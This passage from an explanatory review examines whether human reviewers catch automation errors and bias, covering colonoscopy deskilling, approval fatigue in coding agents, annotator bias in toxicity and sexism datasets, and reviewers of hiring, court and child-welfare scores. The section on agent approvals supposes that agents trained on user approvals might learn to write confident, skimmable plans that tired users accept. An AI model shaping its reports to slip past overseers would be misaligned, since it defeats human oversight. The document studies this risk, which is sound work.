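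The four requirements for a handover are therefore not independent, although the 66 percent calculation assumed they were. A better machine can detect more of the cases it can't handle, but it also gives people less reason to pay attention and less chance to keep up their skills.

The loss of skill may not show at first. The call workers in Allegheny County who corrected faulty risk scores had learned the job before the county adopted the tool. People hired later may never have made these decisions without it.

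Bainbridge's paper presents an argument rather than measurements. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Case studies can show that a problem still occurs, but not how often. The Tempe crash supports only the part of the argument about attention. It isn't evidence that people lose skills, since nothing suggests that the driver had forgotten how to brake.

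### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the live image. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent of the later ones (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent CI 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

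The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop, such as the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The review calls the result an early signal.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

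| Examinations that found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the gain did not last, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the software.

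The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of two. This trial also had no random assignment and measured something different. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough for their own skills to decline. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. There is also some evidence in the opposite direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and reported better later results among those who had trained with AI.

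Colonoscopy is an indirect test of Bainbridge's argument. Looking for polyps is routine work, and a doctor who uses AI still performs the whole examination, so the doctor gets far more practice than someone who takes over from a machine twice a year.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they take certain actions, such as running a command or changing a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face a stream of requests while trying to get their own work done, so they stop reading closely, which the industry calls *approval fatigue*. Over longer periods, they do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.

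If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may also learn to present plans that a tired person will accept, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

This position paper presents no new data, and the support for its claims varies. The claim that experienced users take shortcuts rests on studies such as Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about the loss of skill mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including what they call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of the evidence that supervising agents is tedious and hard to sustain comes from users' own accounts, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

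*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. Both companies are well placed to know, but they also have a commercial reason to interrupt their customers less.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Showing that would take studies that follow the same users over months.

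The paper gives no measured approval rate, and a high rate would not prove that users had stopped paying attention. If 98 of 100 requested actions are harmless, a careful user will approve those 98. More useful measures would be the share of harmful actions that users approve and whether that share rises as they handle more requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, which could provide both measures.

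*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than a study of real users, to show that asking a user about more actions can stop fewer harmful ones if the user tires quickly enough. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them harmful. If it asks about 50, including eight of the harmful ones, and the user catches three quarters of those eight, the user stops six. If it asks about all 500 and the tired user catches only 40 percent of the harmful ones, the user stops four. Asking less often is safer in this example, but two harmful actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. How many harmful actions go unseen depends on how well the agent recognises which actions need a person's review.

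## Bias in the data, and what labellers do to it

Bias in the data seldom triggers human review. The cases it affects fit the patterns the model learned, so the model scores them as confidently as any others. People therefore have to look for the bias, and their chances of finding it depend on how it entered the data.

### Missing people, stand-in measures and skewed labels

Some people may be missing from the data. If only ten of the 1,000 earlier applicants in the hiring example were non-native speakers, the scoring model would have had little chance to learn what a good answer from one sounds like. Each recording could still be genuine and correctly rated, so nobody would find the fault by checking recordings one at a time. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face detection software that struggles with Black faces, probably because its developers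 trained it largely on white ones.

Seeing the whole collection may not be enough either. Penn State describes an experiment in which researchers showed laypeople the training data for emotion-recognition software. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. Most participants did not notice, unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively. According to the abstract of *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), people relied on the software's performance to judge whether it was biased.

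Developers may also train a model on something easy to record instead of the thing they care about. They may use an interviewer's rating in place of how well an applicant would do the job, or the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. A reviewer who checks a single record will find that the rating or the bill is accurate. Someone who knows the patient might notice that a very sick person has low bills, but one such case looks like an ordinary exception.

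Skewed labels are easier to spot in single items. If an annotator marks a friendly greeting in dialect as abuse, a reader who knows the dialect can see the mistake, but one who shares the annotator's misunderstanding will confirm it. In their model of labelling, Chew and colleagues include ideological bias towards one label in ρ, which stands for an annotator's lasting tendencies.

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) tested how people look for discrimination in single decisions. They taught participants a rule for using three performance scores to decide whether an employee deserved a pay raise. Participants then saw each employee's name, portrait and scores along with the company's decision, and flagged decisions that might be biased. These conditions were unusually favourable for detecting bias, since reviewers seldom have an exact standard of merit.

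Even so, stereotypes changed participants' criterion for flagging a decision as discriminatory. Participants saw more discrimination when a decision fitted the familiar pattern of women losing out and men benefiting. They also flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones. Yet an undeserved raise for a man widens the pay gap as much as an equal raise wrongly denied to a woman, so people who screen decisions this way will miss some of the decisions that produce a disparity.

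### Why a disparity is hard to see case by case

Suppose that a firm invites 30 percent of applicants from group A to interview and 24 percent of applicants from group B. A hiring manager who sees *n* applicants from each group will not observe exactly these rates, because chance affects who happens to apply. The standard error measures how much the observed gap typically varies by chance:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/n + 0.24 × 0.76/n)

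With 50 applicants from each group, this is 8.9 percentage points, which is larger than the gap of 6 points.

| Applicants from each group | Invited from A | Invited from B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 60 | 48 | 1.4 |
| 420 | 126 | 101 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 3.0 |

The table shows the expected numbers, but actual numbers vary by chance. A manager with 50 applicants from each group would invite at least as many from group B as from group A more than a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation. A manager who saw ten applicants from each group a week would need about 42 weeks to see that gap, and would have to keep a tally throughout.

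A common legal test has the same problem with small numbers. Kusner and Loftus describe the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The firm barely passes, since 24 is exactly 80 percent of 30. With 15 and 12 invitations it also barely passes, but one fewer invitation for group B would lower the ratio to 73 percent.

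Noticing a disparity is therefore largely a task for people who study totals. Even they cannot tell from the totals whether the gap is unfair, because the groups' qualifications may differ. After 1,000 applicants from each group, group B has 60 fewer invitations than group A, but even if the gap is unfair, the totals don't identify which of group B's 760 rejected applicants should have been invited.

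People can also misread totals. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that judgments of discrimination depend on whether people learn who was accepted or who was rejected. People expect equal numbers from each group in whichever list they see, and overlook what it implies about the other list. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to a firm, which accepts half of each group. The list of accepted applicants has 40 men and 10 women, which looks unfair to women. The list of rejected applicants has the same numbers, which looks unfair to men. Dividing each number by the number of applicants from that group shows that the firm treated both groups alike.

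The arrangement of figures also affects how easily people detect bias. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants saw the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an invented company. They easily detected unfairness when the better-qualified gender had the lower salary within a department. They had more difficulty when the better-qualified gender earned more but the size of the gap was unfair, as when much better-qualified women earned only slightly more than men.

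### How annotators taught models to flag a dialect

The best-known evidence that annotators add bias comes from research on software that detects toxic language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. The researchers used a word-based detector to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. In both collections, these tweets were more likely to be labelled toxic.

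The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested it on tweets from the same collection that it had not seen.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the annotators' own labels, so the models added to any errors the annotators had already made. In the smaller collection, the model's overall accuracy was higher on African American English, even though it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets. Both figures can be true only if annotators had labelled at least 87 percent of those test tweets offensive, in which case a model could score well by flagging almost everything. That share is not typical of ordinary tweets, because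 the collection's creators had searched for terms from a database of hate speech.

The models repeated the pattern on other tweets. They were more than twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English, and the model trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to call tweets by self-identified Black authors offensive. Calling this bias requires assuming, as the researchers say they do, that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another.

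Some of the annotators' bias came from missing context. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in and asked them to consider it, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. This part of the experiment covered 1,351 tweets in both dialects, each rated five times in each condition. Annotators may have changed their answers partly to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also did not train a model on the new labels, so it does not show how much a model would improve.

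### Beliefs predict labels better than race does

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines which annotators produce such labels. In one study, 641 Americans answered questions about their beliefs and rated 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. A scale of racist beliefs measured how far participants denied racial inequality or resented minorities. People who scored higher on it tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). The score accounts for about a third of the variation in these ratings.

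The second study was closer to how developers build a real dataset. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Some of this variation may reflect differing views on free speech rather than prejudice, but a model trained on the labels learns it whatever the cause.

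Black and white annotators in the first study did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. The study had only five such posts and could have missed a difference, but the result suggests that recruiting a racially mixed team is not enough to remove this bias. Choosing annotators for their politics may not be enough either. Sap and colleagues note that some older datasets were labelled by annotators who had been selected for liberal views or given detailed definitions, and that researchers still found bias against the dialect in some of those datasets.

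The same paper includes a small test of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's parent company. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings given by annotators with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by other annotators (0.17). The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this a pilot study. These experiments are still good evidence of how annotators' attitudes get into labels, but they are several years old and are weak evidence of how current language models treat the dialect.

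### Who labels the newer datasets

More recent work confirms that the choice of annotators affects what a dataset measures. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. In a pilot, they had recruited people by country of residence alone, which let in participants whose labels differed markedly from the others', including one of a different nationality. For the final dataset, they also required annotators to be nationals of the country and born there.

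The stricter rule makes it clearer whose views the labels represent, but it also excludes immigrants who live in the same community and read the same comments. Each final team had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. Under a majority vote, the men would outvote the woman on whether a comment demeaned women whenever they both disagreed with her. Bazaid and Zubiaga published every annotator's labels, so other researchers can count how often that happened.

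They also found that models with fairly similar overall scores made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, too often classified religious advice on modesty as sexist, even when given the annotators' definition. Smaller models trained on the annotators' labels missed implicit sexism. An auditor who compared only overall scores would miss that one model tends to silence religious commenters while the others leave women exposed to subtler abuse.

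Much less is known about bias in preference data, which records annotators' choices between chatbot responses, partly because developers disclose so little about the annotators. Xu and colleagues, in their position paper on human label variation, cite an analysis by Chalkidis which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how those annotators were trained. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a group is missing from the annotators.

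Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that asking people to choose between two responses favours assertive or rhetorically striking ones. Being chosen is a stand-in measure, in the sense described above, for being better. Suppose that annotators prefer the more assertive of two equally good responses 55 percent of the time. No annotator would notice such a small bias, but training uses their combined choices. Over 10,000 pairs, the preference is ten standard errors away from an even split, which is enough for a reward model to learn to score assertive responses higher.

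A bias that annotators share does more damage than independent errors, which partly cancel out. But Chew and colleagues cite work showing that errors with no pattern at the level of individuals can still bias a model.

### Collecting new data and choosing a new target

Collecting data about a missing group may not make models perform equally well across groups. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared earlier Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny and found none that combined several dialects, annotators matched to each dialect, and a record of each annotator's labels. The closest had 964 tweets in mixed dialects, all labelled by the same three people. Their dataset is seven times as large and covers three dialects separately. Even so, models did worse on Egyptian Arabic, and the differences the researchers examined between the test sets did not fully explain why.

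The clearest case of people reducing dataset bias involves a stand-in measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance records, without using race. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. Doctors considered enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile, using more information from their records.

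The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the measure would have passed a conventional validity check.

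Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each model had to predict.

| Target of the prediction | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
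| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help, to 26.7 percent. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose. The study's more famous estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no model can know in advance, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what changing the prediction target can achieve.

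The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national sample of nearly 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the bias was not peculiar to one hospital. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. These figures describe the models' predictions and do not show whether any patient became healthier.

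The doctors who decided on enrolment could see individual patients' records but corrected very little of the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. The auditors knew what the software was predicting and could compare thousands of patients. They had records of each patient's race, as well as diagnoses and laboratory results to check the scores against. Leaving race out of the model had not prevented the disparity, and the auditors needed the records of race to find it. Once they had found the cause, they could work with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, whereas a doctor could only change one patient's enrolment.

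An audit does not always need so much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a statistical measure could identify the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patients (about 3 percent of those available), half of them Black and half white. The researchers knew which targets to compare because Obermeyer and colleagues had already diagnosed the problem. If nobody suspects the target yet, a doctor who keeps seeing very sick patients with low scores could provide the first clue, if somebody collects such reports and has the records to check them.

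## Whether reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations

Doctors corrected little of the cost software's bias, but advocates of human oversight argue that reviewers will correct biased recommendations. To do so, a reviewer has to notice the bias, disagree with it and be less biased than the machine. A disparity is hard to notice in single cases, but an experimenter can tell reviewers about it and see whether they then resist it.

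### How a gap can shrink without a correction

Suppose that hiring software recommends inviting 50 percent of applicants from group A and 30 percent from group B. The manager invites 60 percent of the applicants the software recommends and 40 percent of the others, regardless of group. The manager therefore invites 50 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B. The gap falls from 20 points to 4, although the manager has neither noticed nor corrected any bias. Deciding by coin toss would remove the gap altogether.

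Let *h* be the share of recommended applicants whom reviewers invite, and *l* the share of the others whom they invite. Let *d* be the advantage, in percentage points, that reviewers give group A over group B when the software's recommendation is the same. Then

gap after review = (h − l) × software's gap + d

The value of d is negative when reviewers accept applicants from group B whom the software wrongly rejected, which is what advocates have in mind, but positive when reviewers share the software's prejudice, and the gap may then end up wider than the software's. Comparing the gap before and after review is not enough to show that reviewers corrected anything, because the gap also shrinks when h and l move closer together. This happens whenever reviewers disregard the software, for good reasons or bad.

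### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which represented work. They also received play money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which represented a loan.

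The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the model took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

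Professionals given the discriminatory model were as willing to follow it as those given the fair model were to follow theirs. Neither group followed its model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the grades.

| | Gender | Nationality |
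|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Choices still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Even this loose reliance was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The fair model removed the gender preference but not the preference for Germans, which the professionals already held. In a survey before the task, 60 percent said they preferred German applicants, with Germans tending to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. On nationality, the reviewers were at least as biased as the fair model, and their overrides restored a bias its designers had tried to remove.

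Gaudeul and colleagues also worried that a fair model might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, by giving them a reliable baseline to adjust. They found no sign of this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions.

Adding numbers, the task in the experiment, is a poor substitute for a real job. The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the generic model's advice, because it was more accurate than the fair model's (91 compared with 85 percent for hiring), though the researchers did not check this on separate data. Professionals may face similar incentives at work. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

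The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and calls the findings particularly relevant to implementing the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limitations. The professionals in this experiment knew the system's most important limitation, but this knowledge made no measurable difference to how far they followed its advice.

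### Choosing candidates with racially biased advice

In another experiment, American participants showed no detectable racial preference of their own, but they favoured whichever group the AI's recommendations favoured. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 online participants to screen CVs for 16 occupations, half of them high status and half low status. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him, so every remaining trial had two choices from one group and one from the other.

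The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set the direction and strength of its bias. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. Under the severe bias, which was hypothetical, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

| Advice | Participants favoured white candidates, high-status jobs | Participants favoured white candidates, low-status jobs |
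|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Favours white candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Favours the other group about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or balanced advice, participants' choices were close enough to an even split that chance could explain the difference. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it 85 to 91 percent of the time.

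The 90 percent figure is the share of trials in which participants chose both white candidates and one of the others, not the share of chosen candidates who were white. White candidates therefore had about a 95 percent chance of selection and the others about 55 percent. That is still a large disparity. The lower rate is 58 percent of the higher one, well below the threshold in the 80 percent rule.

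The AI's recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor. When the advice was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percent less likely to prefer white candidates than with no advice. Hiring experience did not predict who would resist the recommendations.

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, which is supposed to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Taking the test first seemed to make people choose against stereotype more often. For high-status jobs, for example, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates rose by about 13 percent. The evidence is weak because no single comparison was significant, although the test's effect differed significantly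 between high-status and low-status jobs. People's test scores did not help to predict their choices. The significant difference was also between types of job, not types of advice, so it does not show that the test helps people resist a biased AI.

### What a simulated adviser can show

Because the adviser was simulated, Wilson and colleagues could separate the effect of biased advice from other differences between employers. They could also reverse the bias, and found that people followed advice against white candidates as readily as advice in their favour. It is therefore hard to explain the shift in choices as participants using the advice as an excuse to act on their own prejudice.

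The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm such advice would do in a real firm. The qualified candidates were about equally good by design, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. With four minutes and no other way to break a tie, that might be reasonable. The experiment did not test whether a recruiter would pass over a clearly better candidate because software recommended someone else. Nobody's job depended on the outcome, and participants had no colleagues or later hires to answer for.

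Participants also had little chance of noticing a pattern, because each saw only four sets of candidates, one of them without advice. An unbiased AI that picked two of four equally qualified candidates at random would choose both white candidates a sixth of the time, so a single recommendation of two white candidates is weak evidence of bias.

People often notice errors when a task has clear right answers. In a classification experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82 percent of participants said afterwards that they had detected errors in a biased AI's advice, and 93 percent did so if the researchers had warned them about errors. The article concludes that a warning reduces how much of the AI's bias people adopt. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were also warned, but they had no visible right answer to check the advice against, because they could not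 inspect an applicant's future performance as they could a misclassified sample.

### Teachers who let harsh marks stand

Biased software can harm people by scoring them too low, and reviewers may be especially reluctant to correct such errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were right. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and half that it came from an algorithm.

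When teachers reviewed a harsh mark, their final marks were an average of 1.4 points from the correct mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap from the correct mark was 22 percent larger when they thought the original came from an algorithm. With lenient marks, the supposed source made no significant difference.

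Goulas and colleagues call this distance the "grading fairness gap", but their experiment did not distinguish between groups of pupils, so it bears on discrimination only by inference. If software marked one group three points too low and everyone else correctly, teachers who behaved as they did here would leave about half of the disparity in place, or slightly less if they believed a colleague had given the marks.

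The cause of the effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief that a harsh algorithm is competent. But the teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, and they gave these ratings after they had revised the mark. The result is troubling mainly because the task was so easy. Teachers could find the correct mark by counting the right answers, but recruiters and judges can't check a recommendation that way.

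### Judges who added a disparity of their own

Field evidence from American courts shows that overrides can create disparities as well as pass them on. Kentucky judges received risk scores as part of a bail reform. A study by Albright, summarised by Pruss, found that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in pretrial release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) adds that Albright found a wider gap in these decisions than in either the tool's recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions without it. In the formula, these judges had a large positive d.

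Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges' departures from the score's advice varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. Race was the only one of these characteristics associated with harsher sentences, and Black defendants received them. Youth tends to raise predicted risk, but judges may see it as a reason for mercy. Pruss notes that following the score would have lengthened young people's sentences, and the judges' departures prevented some of this.

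The same overrides therefore protected one group from the score and disadvantaged another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the racial difference. The difference does not by itself prove prejudice, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge may properly consider.

These two states may not be typical. The first randomised trial of a risk score in court found no significant change in judges' error rates, either overall or for either sex or any racial group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk scores change racial disparities, though few of the studies were of high quality. A judge is not always less biased than a machine. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm for bail decisions reduced jailing by up to 42 percent while narrowing racial disparities.

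A judge's involvement can make a process look fair even if the judge corrects nothing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's, but this difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the difference only narrowed. A court could therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who lets every biased recommendation through, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

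### A smaller gap at the child-welfare hotline

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers also caught some of the faulty risk scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20.

| Share of children | Black | White | Gap |
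|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone would have investigated | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Of these, workers did not investigate | −22.3% | −17.6% | |
| Workers investigated in addition | +13.1% | +19.5% | |
| Workers investigated in total | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Each figure is a percentage of the children of that race. The paper prints 29.5 percent for the white children whom workers added, but only 19.5 percent fits its totals.

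Most of the reduction came from investigating fewer Black children. The share of Black children investigated fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share of white children investigated rose by only about 2. According to calculations from the table, when the tool's recommendation was to investigate, workers investigated 69 percent of the Black children and 65 percent of the white children. When it was not to investigate, they investigated 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children.

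Whatever the tool recommended, the workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child, so they were not correcting for the racial pattern in the scores. The racial gap in investigations was smaller than the gap in the tool's recommendations because the workers often disagreed with the tool. They were only about 25 points more likely to investigate a child when the tool recommended it, which reduces a gap of 20 points to 5. The other 4 points of the gap in investigations are d, the extra chance of investigation for Black children with the same recommendation. This need not reflect prejudice, because Black children above the threshold were also more likely to have the very highest scores.

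The interviews fit this reading fairly well. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in 2021. Some said that they never looked at a family's race, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers thought that the tool gave too much weight to a family's use of public services, which creates records that seeing a private therapist does not. Black families in the county tend to have more of these records, so giving the records less weight would narrow the gap even if workers never considered race. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score to a family whose child was already in custody, and the worker saw no point in an investigation.

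Five workers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported to the hotline. One, reviewing the case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Such workers may have corrected for bias in individual cases, but the totals show no overall correction. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county had a new version of the tool.

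*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison after the county supplied better data. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers, so the main result held. But in the new data the workers investigated only about 47 percent of these children, while following the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59 percent. A policy that investigates fewer families can have a smaller gap for that reason alone. However, the relative difference also narrowed. Black children were 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool and 16 percent more likely under the workers.

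### The tool also narrowed the workers' gap

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Nobody planned to let the tool decide alone, and they call a comparison with that policy "purely theoretical". Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the findings.

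Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from the home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a smaller reduction in the investigation gap, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, but they cover fewer years and count individual children instead of reports.

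The tool narrowed the workers' gap even though its own gap was wide. Before the tool, workers were 6 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same risk score, which they could not yet see. The tool roughly halved this difference, which is d in the formula. Because workers followed the tool only loosely, the formula suggests that little of its own gap passed into their decisions. Decisions also varied less from one worker to another.

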